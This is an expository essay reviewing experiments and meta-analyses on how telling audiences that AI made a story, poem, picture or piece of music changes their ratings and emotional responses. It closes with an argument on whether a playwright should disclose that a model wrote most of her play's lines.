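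The researchers also excluded 43 of their original 300 participants (14%) for failing to identify the author label they had just seen. Real audiences also include people who overlook or forget such information. If 14% of theatregoers miss or forget the programme note, its average effect on the whole audience will be smaller than its effect on those who remember it.

### How much the effect varies

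A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it gives a better idea of how widely a finding applies than a single study does. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of responses to pictures. It grouped them into how a picture looks, how people feel about it and what they think it means, which covers judgements of skill, creativity and depth. The AI label had a small negative effect on looks and feelings, and a moderate negative effect on meaning.

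Dutton might have expected an AI label to affect ratings of skill most, because a word like "skilful" describes what the maker did. But people also rated colours and brightness slightly lower when a work had an AI label, though only six studies measured such qualities.

The effects varied so much that de Rooij doubted there was a fixed bias against AI art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reported that online experiments found stronger effects than those in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij pointed out that many of the studies presented the AI as an independent artist, which isn't how most artists use it. Both points suggest that the typical experiment exaggerates the effect an AI label would have in a gallery.

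*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered a much wider field, combining 440 effects from 76,142 people who had responded to AI in areas including medicine, finance and entertainment. The average effect was −0.21, meaning that people responded less favourably to AI on average. The 95% confidence interval, −0.29 to −0.14, excludes zero.

The prediction interval was far wider than the confidence interval, from −1.20 to 0.78. It shows where the true effect in one new setting will probably fall, whereas the confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average across all settings. If researchers tested a hundred new products or texts of the kinds in the analysis, about 95 of the true effects should lie within the prediction interval, which runs from a very large penalty for AI to a large advantage.

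The spread of true effects around the average was about 0.5. If these effects follow a bell curve, the AI label would help in about a third of settings and do at least medium-sized harm (d below −0.5) in more than a quarter. The playwright therefore can't predict from the average how a programme note will affect the reception of her play. The note might have no effect, but the same average is also compatible with a fairly small chance of serious damage.

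Her own uncertainty is probably smaller than that interval implies. The interval includes studies of robots, for which the average effect was −0.83, and of medical and legal decisions where a mistake could hurt someone. The average for entertainment and lifestyle was −0.18. The results of Raj and colleagues' experiments on creative writing were much more consistent, with 14 of the 16 finding a significant penalty. But the experiments were also similar to one another. All of them asked Americans recruited online to read something short, which is very different from paying to see a two-hour play.

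*Not all AI is created equal* also found that effects shrank as studies became more realistic. This agrees with de Rooij's comparison of galleries with online experiments, but it offers a theatre little reassurance, because only 21 of the 440 effects came from field settings, and those averaged −0.25, no smaller than the rest.

Resistance to AI may also be weakening. The average effect in the consumer research was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published from 2020 to 2023. Part of the change may come from differences in what the studies tested, since the newer ones didn't simply repeat the older ones.

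### Why the label lowers ratings

Random assignment shows that the label caused the lower ratings, but not why. To find out, researchers usually ask participants further questions, such as how authentic the story seemed, and test statistically whether the answers account for the lower ratings (mediation analysis).

Raj and colleagues tested the role of authenticity in eight experiments. The AI label lowered ratings of authenticity, and people who found a text more authentic also rated it more highly. Overall, the label reduced evaluations by 0.327. When the researchers compared readers who found the text equally authentic, the reduction was only 0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly 90% of the penalty therefore seems to occur because the label makes texts seem less authentic.

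That is less conclusive than it sounds, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but not the feelings of authenticity. Someone who disliked a story might have called it inauthentic for that reason, which would produce much the same statistics. In one of the experiments, ratings of humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness and effort each accounted for the penalty too, so a general good or bad impression could have influenced all the answers. Authenticity was still linked to the ratings after the researchers took the other measures into account, but "inauthentic" may mean little more than "not by a person", in which case it wouldn't do much to explain the penalty.

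A firmer test would vary one suspected cause and keep the label the same. Kruger and colleagues did this for effort in 2004. They told some people that a poet had spent four hours on a poem and others that the same poem had taken eighteen hours, and the second group rated it more highly. This tendency to judge a work better when it seems to have taken more time or labour is called the effort heuristic.

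An AI label changes how much effort people think went into a work. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the 200-word story. The typical answer was 148 minutes with the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes with the AI label. These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high guesses. In all three groups, people who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more.

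Todasco and Cesare then estimated how much the AI label reduced enjoyment by making the story seem quick to write. For one story, they estimated a reduction of about one point on the seven-point scale, but also an increase of about 1.1 points from some other effect of the label, so the two effects cancelled out. Perhaps readers thought less of a story that took six minutes but were impressed that an AI could write it. It is at least as likely that people who enjoyed the story assumed it had taken longer to write, in which case the estimated reduction is too large. The analysis was exploratory, and a study would have to vary the stated writing time under an AI label to settle the question.

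Another theory is that readers want an author with a mind. In several experiments by Raj and colleagues, people's ratings of how well the author understood human feelings and experiences accounted for the penalty. The researchers also tried to change those beliefs by having some participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities before the story. The article changed what participants thought AI could do, but it did not reduce the penalty. Participants may have believed that an AI could recognise grief while still doubting that it could feel any. Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that people mark AI writing down because they underestimate the technology.

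*Defending humankind* argues that people judge AI art as less creative because it threatens their belief that creativity is uniquely human. It reports four experiments with 1,708 people in which the same work seemed less creative under an AI label. The effect was stronger among people who held that belief more firmly, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. Raj and colleagues measured a similar feeling, the sense that AI threatened the reader's own identity, in two experiments, but it didn't explain the penalty in either. Neither finding refutes the other, because the first concerns pictures or music, the second concerns stories, and the studies measured threat differently.

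The penalty might also come from readers marking the human version up instead of marking the AI version down. An unlabelled group helps to separate these possibilities. Todasco and Cesare's unlabelled story scored lowest of the three, so there was no sign that the AI label lowered scores, although the differences were too small to rely on. For Queneau's exercises, the AI passage lost 7.5 points when both passages had true labels and gained 6.2 when the labels were swapped. Because both labels always appeared together, their effects can't be separated.

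People seem to judge human and AI work more differently when they see the two side by side. Horton, White and Iyengar found in 2023 that pictures labelled human-made seemed more creative when people compared them with pictures labelled AI-made. In the consumer research, the average effect was −0.38 when the same people judged both AI and human versions, and −0.19 when each person judged only one. A bookshop that put AI novels next to human ones could therefore expect a larger negative effect than one that labelled a single book. But the studies behind the two averages also differed in other ways, so judging both versions may not explain the whole difference.

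### Which readers and which kinds of help

The average effect of an AI label can hide opposite responses among readers. Among Todasco and Cesare's participants, each standard deviation increase in positive feeling about AI went with a rise in willingness to recommend the story of 1.17 points under the AI label, but only 0.39 under the human one. People who disliked AI preferred the story with the human label, while enthusiasts did not. A play that openly used AI might do well at a technology festival and badly at a theatre whose subscribers dislike the use of AI.

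Age may also matter. De Rooij found stronger penalties among older people looking at pictures, which could mean that attitudes will soften as younger audiences replace them. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by age, gender or familiarity with AI among readers of creative writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), however, found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, although the negative reactions in that study were mainly to social and personal messages. All these studies compared people who already differed in age, knowledge and opinions, so the results show who reacts more strongly but not whether age or knowledge is the reason.

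The evidence on whether it matters how much the AI did is also mixed. In the consumer research, the average effect was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and a negligible −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. That suggests readers should judge a writer's work only slightly more harshly if she discloses that she used AI for research or corrections. But Raj and colleagues' readers made no distinction between an AI that wrote alone and a person who wrote with one. A precise label may get a more lenient response than a vague one like "using an AI model", which lets readers assume the AI did most of the work. That remains a guess until someone tests it by varying only the amount of detail in the label.

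### Quality when nobody knows the author

A disclosure penalty doesn't show that AI writes badly. PsyPost quotes Raj making this point about his own experiments. Comparing the quality of the texts requires a blind evaluation, in which readers don't know who or what wrote them.

The results depend on who is reading and how the researchers used the model. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' style-imitation experiment, expert readers disliked the model's writing at first but favoured it after further training, which also removed many of the signs that AI had written it. Leading AI detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts produced from a prompt alone but only 3% of those from the further-trained model. The experts therefore initially disliked the writing partly because of its recognisable AI habits.

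General readers have been easier to please, and other tests have also found that they favour AI stories. Sears and Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Every participant saw an author label, true or false, so the test wasn't blind. The AI stories' advantage was about as large as the average penalty that Raj and colleagues measured for the AI label.

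The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence tested readers on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors, including award winners. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 people who voted preferred the AI stories. The voters were volunteers, and four stories of each kind are too few to represent AI or human fiction in general. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia without naming the authors. The AI stories did slightly better, but with so few readers and only one human story, the readers could easily have just disliked that Moravia story.

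All these tests used short texts, so they don't show that a model can match a professional novelist or dramatist at full length. A 350-word text can't reveal a writer's skill at holding a plot together over 300 pages. The tests also used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they probably underestimate how well current models write short pieces.

A theatre could test the quality of the 900 generated lines by holding a reading without telling the audience who wrote them. If it asked for opinions only after handing out the full programme note, it couldn't tell how much of a poor score was due to the note.

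## How belief about the author changes emotional response

People can think slightly less of a speech because a model wrote it and still cry when they hear it. Suppose the play's 900 generated lines include a daughter's speech to her dead mother. One man's heart beats faster, and the woman beside him is close to tears. A teenager behind them has forgotten that he is in a theatre, and his father is certain that the playwright lost her own mother.

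Researchers have studied all these responses as "emotional impact", but an AI label can change one of them and leave another alone.

| Response | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt arousal | How stirred up or calm someone feels, pleasantly or not | Ratings; pupil size, skin response, heart activity |
| Being moved | Feeling touched, often with a sense of closeness to other people | Ratings |
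| Absorption | Getting caught up in a story or an imagined scene | Ratings; asking whether people imagined a story; time spent reading |
| Emotion attributed to the maker | How much feeling or sensitivity people think the maker had | Ratings |

Almost all the evidence comes from people rating their own feelings. Someone who thinks it foolish to cry over a machine's work may report less emotion than they felt. Bodily measures avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. In *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, He and Sun (2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners and warned that wider pupils can reflect attention, novelty or mental effort as well as emotion. They also distinguish recognising an emotion from feeling it, because a listener can hear that a piece is sad without becoming sad.

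### Experiments that change only the label

Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, showed 249 people in Spain a video of a painting taking shape in time with improvised piano music. An AI had made both the painting and the music. The researchers told some viewers this and told the others that two named human artists had made them. On a scale from 0 to 10, viewers who credited people reported more emotion than those who credited an AI (4.09 against 3.17, d = 0.35). The gap was about twice as large for the sensitivity that viewers attributed to the artist (5.84 against 4.03, d = 0.68).

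The emotion question used the Spanish verb *emocionar*, which can mean either to move or to excite, so the answers probably mix the two. The researchers then ran a similar experiment in English, with 250 people and a piece of music on its own. The emotion scores were 5.58 and 5.18, a difference small enough to be due to chance (d = 0.18). A longer questionnaire about feelings such as awe and fascination gave a d of 0.22, which was significant only on a one-sided test, where only a difference in the predicted direction counts. The gap in sensitivity stayed almost the same, at 0.66.

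Anyone who believes that an AI feels nothing should give it a low score for sensitivity, so a low score needn't be a sign of prejudice. The averages of 4.03 in one experiment and 5.53 in the other are more surprising. Tolstoy would have expected people who doubted the artist's feelings to share fewer of them. In these experiments, though, the feeling attributed to the artist dropped a lot, while the drop in what the audience felt was small or uncertain.

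Other studies of music have also found that arousal is hard to change. He and Sun describe five experiments in which Shank and colleagues (2023) credited some human-composed excerpts to an AI. The AI label made people like classical pieces less, but it had no consistent effect on liking for electronic ones. It affected arousal and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) less consistently than liking. Ansani and colleagues (2025) played identical recordings of classical piano to 120 people, describing them sometimes as a human pianist's performance and sometimes as an AI piano's. Listeners found the supposed AI performances less engaging and reported less positive emotion, but their arousal hardly differed.

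An AI label may even improve listeners' response to pop music. Chia and colleagues (2025) played 64 people eight AI-generated songs and randomly credited half to an AI and half to a person. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* explains that each excerpt was a 30-second chorus credited to an invented composer, such as "Victoria Moore" or "TuneSoft". The AI label didn't lower the ratings, and positive emotion was higher with it. This could be chance, since the sample was small and the researchers measured several responses. But it fits the pattern in Shank's experiments, where the penalty was weaker for a genre people already associate with machines.

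Only one study in the review, by Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou (2025), combined a label experiment with bodily measures. In two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, listeners who believed that music came from an AI reported less intense emotion. They also showed less activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body. The researchers interpreted this as a response to threat, and the label's effects were stronger among people who thought creativity was uniquely human. If they are right, a theatre that measured its audience's heartbeats could mistake unease about AI authorship for excitement about the play.

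### Being moved and getting absorbed

Of all emotional responses, being moved seems the most likely to depend on whether the maker is human. People often feel moved when they witness reunions, sacrifices or acts of kindness, and some psychologists think the feeling comes from a sudden sense of closeness to others. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) therefore expected songs to move people less if they were told an AI had made them. They played three songs with Norwegian lyrics to 400 British and American listeners who didn't understand Norwegian. Before each song, participants read a short description of the musician or AI model supposedly behind it, which showed the maker behaving well, badly or neutrally.

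After a neutral description, people who thought a human had made the song rated how much it moved them at about 55 out of 100. The estimate for those who thought an AI had made it was 4.3 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4 points lower to 1.8 points higher. The AI description had no significant effect on how moved people felt, how connected they felt to the music or any other measure. But the researchers had planned the study to detect effects of about d = 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed one as small as the average penalty for creative writing.

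Describing the maker's bad behaviour had a clearer effect than saying whether the maker was human or AI. When the description said, for example, that a musician had bullied young artists who came for guidance, the song moved people 6.6 points less than after a neutral description. The experiment found no reliable evidence that this drop was smaller for AI models. It could measure the effect of behaviour more precisely because every participant heard songs with all three kinds of description, whereas each person read only about humans or only about AI. Still, the comparison suggests that other facts about a maker can also spoil a song, and may matter more than whether the maker is human.

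In *Exploring listeners' perceptions of AI-generated and human-composed music for functional emotional applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) played participants calm and upbeat music by AI and human composers, with true labels, false labels or none. According to MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say*, a track often moved participants more when they believed that a person had composed it, even if they were wrong. This conflicts with the result for the Norwegian songs. The experiments used different music and gave listeners different amounts of information about the maker, and either difference could explain the conflict.

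The evidence on absorption is more consistent. Instrumental music often makes people imagine a story, such as a chase or a storm. *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) tested whether people do this less when they think no person composed the music. In the study, 300 people in the United States heard eight piano clips. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketelbey, and a program had composed the other four using those pieces as models. While each clip played, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and each label was true half the time.

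Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the music clips labelled as composed by a human and 50% of those labelled as composed by AI. Their ratings of how engaging and vivid the stories were averaged 3.42 on a six-point scale with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label, a difference of about a sixth of the typical spread between people. Whether a person or an AI program had actually composed the piece made no clear difference. Ratings of how moving, intense and enjoyable the music was followed much the same pattern. Wu and Holmes suggest that people imagine less when they don't think anyone is trying to tell them something, but this explanation is tentative because it rests on statistical links between participants' answers.

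The researchers had also run two earlier experiments with longer accounts of how an AI had composed the music. The results were in the same direction but mostly not significant. Those experiments were too small to show whether detail softens the effect, so the playwright can't tell from them whether her full programme note would be safer than a bare label.

There is less evidence on scripts and fiction. In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 American adults about scripts written by people and by a bot. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, readers were as emotionally engaged by the bot's script as by the human one, but enjoyed a script more when they thought a person had written it. The engagement finding compares the scripts themselves, so it doesn't show whether the label affected engagement. Wu and Holmes cite earlier work by Messingschlager and Appel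 in which labels influenced absorption in literature. But Abel and Johnson's participants spent as long reading a story attributed to AI as one attributed to Jason Brown. Reading time is only a rough behavioural sign of absorption, because people also slow down when they are confused.

### Feeling something for a machine's work

People in these experiments still responded to music they believed an AI had made. In the English-language experiment, those who knew that an AI had made the music rated their own emotion at 5.18 out of 10 on average, which is 93% of the other group's average. Listeners imagined a story for half the clips with the AI label. In the experiment with Norwegian songs, people who thought an AI had made the music rated how moved they were at about 50 out of 100. Human musicians had actually written those songs, and software had only altered the singers' voices. The ratings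 therefore show that people can be moved by music they believe an AI made, but they don't measure how moving AI-generated songs are.

In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people in Barcelona 14 video clips of up to 23 seconds, including a film trailer, a skier and an advertisement for ice cream. Some participants heard music from film soundtracks and others heard AI-generated music. The AI group's pupils widened more and they reported more arousal, but the emotion was no more or less pleasant. Because the music itself differed between the groups, the study didn't test the effect of labels. The AI tracks were also less familiar, and unfamiliar music could widen the pupils by attracting attention.

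People may also enjoy AI music without wanting to support it. The University of Dayton describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. But within 60 seconds of listening to an AI-generated song, people rated it as highly as they did when its label said a human had made it. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for instance by sharing it or looking up the artist. Poe's explanation is that "they just don't want to be seen liking it". Some may instead have objected to AI music on moral grounds, even if they enjoyed the song.

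### When there is no label

Audiences often have to guess who made a work. In an online test with 50 pictures, people who chose a picture as their favourite were more likely than others to think a human had made it.

That could happen just because some people call most pictures human, or because some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues removed both influences by comparing each judgement with the one expected from that person's general tendency and how human that picture generally looked. The 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged it were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The link appeared for all 50 pictures. It was almost the same for AI-generated favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), so people weren't just recognising good human art. They also weren't just remembering famous paintings,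 because the figure was 22.6 among people who had never seen any of the pictures before.

Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. Of the people with the highest opinion, 60% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 56% of those believed that a person had made it. The critics were slightly better than the enthusiasts overall at telling AI-generated pictures from human-made ones, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain their mistakes about their favourites.

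Believing that a person made a picture may increase enjoyment, or people may take their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. Something else, such as an apparent intention behind the picture, could make them both like it and think it human. People may also choose their second answer to fit their first. The data don't rule out any of these explanations. The link between enjoyment and belief was stronger among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6), as one would expect if belief affects enjoyment. But the link was still substantial among the enthusiasts, who had less reason to enjoy a picture more because they thought a person made it. Some respondents explained their guesses by the picture's merits. One wrote, "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". Only 1.7% of the explanations mentioned beauty, emotion or similar merits, though, so most people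 either didn't reason this way or didn't say so.

Because respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, they could have chosen it from those they had already decided were human. Porter and Machery (2024) reversed this order in an experiment with poems. Participants read five poems by poets including Shakespeare, Dickinson and Eliot, and five that ChatGPT had written in the styles of other poets. One group of 230 people didn't know who had written any of the poems. They rated each one on fourteen qualities, including how moving it was, and then guessed its author.

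Readers rated the quality of the AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems at 4.18. In the reanalysis by Chen and colleagues, with each extra point a reader was 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written the poem. Readers were also more likely to guess a human author when a poem had moved them more. This misled them, because the poems they liked better were mostly the AI ones.

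Another 466 participants in that experiment saw either an author's name or a statement that an AI program had written the poem. Naming a poet raised quality ratings by 0.81 points. In the group without labels, people rated a poem 0.89 points higher if they thought a person had written it. Belief about the author could therefore account for the 0.81-point increase, but the similarity between the two figures doesn't prove that it did. Some of the increase may reflect respect for the poets.

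The same link appears in Czech poetry. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut existing poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write another stanza. They showed 126 people a mixture of these stanzas and the poets' own continuations. Participants identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time overall, and 40.2% of the time for the modern poems, as opposed to the nonsense verse. They liked the AI stanzas more on average, but their average liking score was 2.3 for stanzas they thought a person had written and 1.0 for those they thought an AI had written.

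The Czech readers guessed the author before rating the poem, while Porter and Machery's readers guessed afterwards. In an earlier study, Chamberlain and colleagues randomly assigned 65 people to either guess who made the images first or rate them first, and the order made no difference to the link between guess and rating. That still doesn't show whether the guess affects the rating or the rating affects the guess, because readers can suspect an AI from a poem's opening line, and this suspicion can affect their rating even if they are asked about the author later.

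To find out which affects the other, researchers have to change either the belief or the enjoyment. In a preliminary study without labels, Wu and Holmes found that 99 people imagined more stories, and more engaging ones, for pieces they thought a human had composed. They then changed the belief in the label experiment and showed that it can cause a difference of this kind. Nobody seems to have run the opposite test, in which researchers change how much people enjoy a work and check whether their guesses about who made it change too. Chen and colleagues propose a version that uses a pleasure unrelated to the work. For example, a researcher could play cheerful music while people look at pictures and remind half of them that the music might be lifting their mood. If people treat enjoyment as a sign of a human maker, those who get the reminder should rely less on their enjoyment when they guess.

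### Learning about the AI afterwards

When a theatre tells its audience about the model only after the play, they have already responded to the daughter's speech without knowing. The disclosure can still change how they remember that feeling, what they say about it and what they feel the next time they hear the speech.

At the end of their music experiment, Agudo and colleagues switched the author they had named, from human to AI or from AI to human. They then repeated their questions about emotion and the artist's sensitivity without playing the music again. The emotion scores didn't change in either group. People who were first told the artist was human now attributed much less sensitivity to the artist (d = 0.65). But those who were first told it was an AI didn't raise their sensitivity scores after the switch. Perhaps they no longer trusted the researchers, or perhaps a poor first impression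 is hard to undo.

On this evidence, late disclosure changes people's opinion of the artist but not the feelings they report. The evidence isn't strong, because people had rated their emotion only a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. The first label had also made little difference to the emotion scores, so a correction had little to undo.

Judgements of the work may be easier to change than reports of emotion. Chen and colleagues cite research by Popescu and colleagues (2026) in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then judged it less favourably after learning that it was AI-generated. The readers in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* also learned about the AI only afterwards. One said, "I see them as examples instead of real parent experiences." That reader had changed their mind about what the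 stories were evidence of, but might still have felt sympathy while reading them. Others objected to an AI sharing human experiences as if it were a person. The stories were presented as reports of real lives, so an audience at an invented play would have less reason to feel a loss.

A better test would measure feelings as they happen. A theatre could record skin responses during the first half of a play, tell a random half of the audience about the model at the interval, and continue recording through the second half. Researchers could then compare what people said about the first half with recordings made before anyone was told. The later recordings would show whether people who know about the model respond differently to the next generated speech.

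### Short clips and whole evenings

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes alone at a screen, listening to a chorus or a minute of piano music, or reading a poem or a short passage. He and Sun conclude that researchers know very little about lasting attachment to AI music or the personal meaning it might gain through repeated listening. A song that a woman played every day after her divorce may matter to her in a way that a 30-second excerpt can't. Learning that a model had composed it could hurt her more for that reason, or it could hardly matter because the memories are her own.

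A novel gives readers many hours to become attached to its characters and to notice if the book lacks substance, while a short story gives them less time for either. In a play, human actors speak the AI-generated lines. An audience might respond to an actor's tears whoever wrote the words, so a label on the script might matter less than one on a recorded song.

Controlled studies outside the laboratory are rare. Dunham and colleagues ran what He and Sun call "lab-in-the-field" experiments, which use laboratory methods in a more natural setting. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Chiarella and colleagues (2022) in which an AI label lowered ratings of abstract paintings at an art fair. The live dance study that varied when spectators learned about the technology was too small to support firm conclusions. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied what people believed about the author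 of a full-length play, concert or novel and then measured how much the work moved them.

The composer David Cope wrote software that imitated Bach and Mozart, and Agudo and colleagues say its early public performances met with contempt and even wrath. But nobody in those audiences heard the same music under another composer's name, so we can't tell how much of the anger the label caused.

A theatre could run such an experiment by handing out two versions of the programme at random, one with the note about the model and one without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect on emotion (d = 0.2), it would need nearly 400 people with each version. Even that might be too few, because people at a play don't respond independently. They hear each other laugh and sniff, and at the interval someone with the note is likely to show it to a neighbour. The theatre could instead give everyone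 at a performance the same programme, but it would then need enough performances to separate the effect of the note from other differences between nights. It would also have to tell people whose programme left out the note about the model before they went home.

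## Whether the label effect is a reason for or against disclosure

If the programme says that a model wrote 900 of the play's 1,000 lines, some people will probably think less of speeches they would otherwise have admired. Opponents of telling the audience treat this label effect as a reason to leave the note out:

1. A label doesn't change the words of a play.
2. How good a script is depends only on its words.
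3. So someone who thinks less of a script because of a label has misjudged it.
4. A theatre shouldn't tell people things that will make them misjudge a script, at least until they have seen the play.
5. So the theatre should withhold the label or delay it.

Supporters use the same finding to reach the opposite conclusion:

1. People respond differently to a play when they learn that a model wrote it.
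2. This shows that they care who wrote it.
3. People are entitled to act on what they care about when they decide what to see.
4. They can't do so if the theatre hides it from them.
5. So the theatre should tell them before they buy a ticket.

### Blind auditions, wine and chocolate

Researchers often call the label effect a bias, which makes it sound like a mistake. The word fits some cases. In 1980 Abbie Conant won an audition for the Munich Philharmonic, playing the trombone behind a screen. The orchestra later demoted her, and she had to go to court to get her position back. Her sex had no bearing on how she played, and the screen had kept it from influencing the judges.

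An unlabelled play differs from the Munich audition, although opponents of AI labels would like it to work the same way. The judges in Munich knew that there was a screen, but most people at an unlabelled play don't know that the theatre is hiding anything, so they judge the speeches as the playwright's own. A competition whose judges know that some entries are AI-generated, but not which ones, would be closer to the audition. An orchestra also owes its candidates an equal chance of a job, but nobody is obliged to buy a ticket to a playwright's work.

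In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave 20 people the same wines at different stated prices, and the tasters enjoyed a wine more when they thought it was expensive. That preference disappeared when they tasted the wines without prices. The extra pleasure was real, but the price misled anyone who took it as a sign of better wine. An AI label may instead reduce enjoyment, if readers who expect stale prose then find the story stale.

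Ethically sourced goods are a different case. Suppose a woman stops buying a brand of chocolate when she learns that children harvested the cocoa. She knows it tastes the same as before, so she hasn't made a mistake. If she said it now tasted bitter, she might be wrong about the taste, but she would still have a good reason not to buy it.

A response to a work's origin is an error when it rests on a false belief, such as that the plot has a hole in it. It is a preference when someone cares about the origin itself, or about something that depends on it, such as whether a writer got paid. One way to distinguish them is to remind people that the words are the same under either label and ask if they still mind. A reader who called a story clumsy because of its label then has a reason to reread it, but a reader who wanted a poem by someone who had lost a brother does not, because the poem still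 wasn't written by such a person.

Some ratings don't fit neatly into either group. Dutton argued that a word like "economical" implies that somebody made choices, so a reader who withdraws it after learning that a model wrote the text may be correcting a mistake. The same could be true of "creative", a rating used in many label experiments.

The experiment in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, by Hiroki Nakano and colleagues, produced signs of both errors and preferences. The researchers asked 261 people in Japan to read short texts, including passages from novels and a prose poem, and rate the author. They then told readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences and repeated the questions. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

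Of the 929 comments that explained people's ratings, 132 complained about style, often calling it mechanical or unnatural. The highlighted sentences were no more artificial than the rest, though some readers may have noticed real awkwardness when they looked again. Other comments were closer to preferences, including 82 from readers who thought AI was inappropriate for that kind of writing, most often personal letters or attempts to persuade. When the researchers said that AI had written none of a text, some readers mistakenly praised the author's intelligence and sincerity.

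Opponents of disclosure are therefore right that labels can cause errors, but that doesn't justify hiding the model's role. Danto and Dutton dispute their second premise, and their fourth would let a chocolate company hide child labour if knowing about it spoiled the taste. Without the note, audiences would also go on believing, mistakenly, that the playwright wrote the dialogue.

The supporters' second premise is also too strong, because some of the change in response comes from low expectations of AI. But there would still be a reason to tell people even if the label effect disappeared, since most say in surveys that they want to know about AI in creative work, and people can object to how something was made without enjoying it any less, as viewers of the Sorolla-style pictures did.

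### What silence is worth

A playwright who accepts this may still find that telling her audience costs her money. Suppose she expects to earn £10,000 from the play. If she tells the audience about the 900 lines, she loses 6.2% of her takings, or £620. If she says nothing and someone exposes her, she loses half, or £5,000. Her expected loss from silence is £5,000 multiplied by the chance of exposure, so the two options cost the same when that chance is:

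620 / 5,000 = 0.124

On these figures, she would make more money by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure was above 12.4%.

Both inputs are illustrative. The 6.2% is the average drop in readers' ratings that Raj and colleagues found, not a measured drop in sales. The loss of half her income after exposure is invented. The table shows how likely exposure must be, under other assumptions, before staying silent no longer earns her more than disclosing.

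| Income lost by telling the audience | If exposure costs a quarter of income | If it costs half | If it costs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 6.2% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

If telling the audience had no downside, even a slight chance of exposure would make disclosure safer than silence. Having no downside is a realistic possibility for some works, since Abel and Johnson's readers were as willing to pay for the rest of a story when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a person had.

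The timing of the consequences makes silence more tempting than the table suggests. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that when academics disclose AI use, colleagues immediately receive their work less favourably, and the disclosure stays on the record. The harm is greatest for work that might prove important. Academics can also talk themselves out of disclosing by treating early conversations with a model as preliminary work that later drafts replaced. A playwright faces similar pressures, since a programme note could hurt her on opening night, while exposure might come years later or never.

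### What honesty and exposure cost

The best evidence on how disclosing AI use affects trust comes mostly from ordinary work. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use, and that students' trust in a professor who used it for grading dropped by 16%. Softer wording didn't prevent the loss, even when it said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output.

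Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves, so Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being open may be the better policy. That depends on how often people get caught, which their experiments didn't measure. If disclosure reduced trust and income by 20%, and exposure halved income, staying silent would still lose less income on average unless the chance of exposure reached 40%. Nobody has shown that trust and income fall together in this way, and a theatregoer relies on a playwright much less than a client relies on a designer.

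Nakano and colleagues also found that the larger the share of a text AI had supposedly written, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likeability. As the share rose, ratings of how caring the author seemed fell only about half as steeply for imaginative writing as for factual descriptions. Still, one reader of an imaginative piece, told that AI was responsible for 30% of it, objected that "it doesn't feel heartfelt". People answered the same questions twice, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

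Disclosure could also harm some writers more than others. Cheong and colleagues tested this by varying the photograph, name, pronouns and biography attached to a news article, so that its supposed author was Asian, Black or white, and a man, a woman or non-binary. Among the 1,970 human raters, the penalty for AI assistance didn't differ significantly by the author's race or gender.

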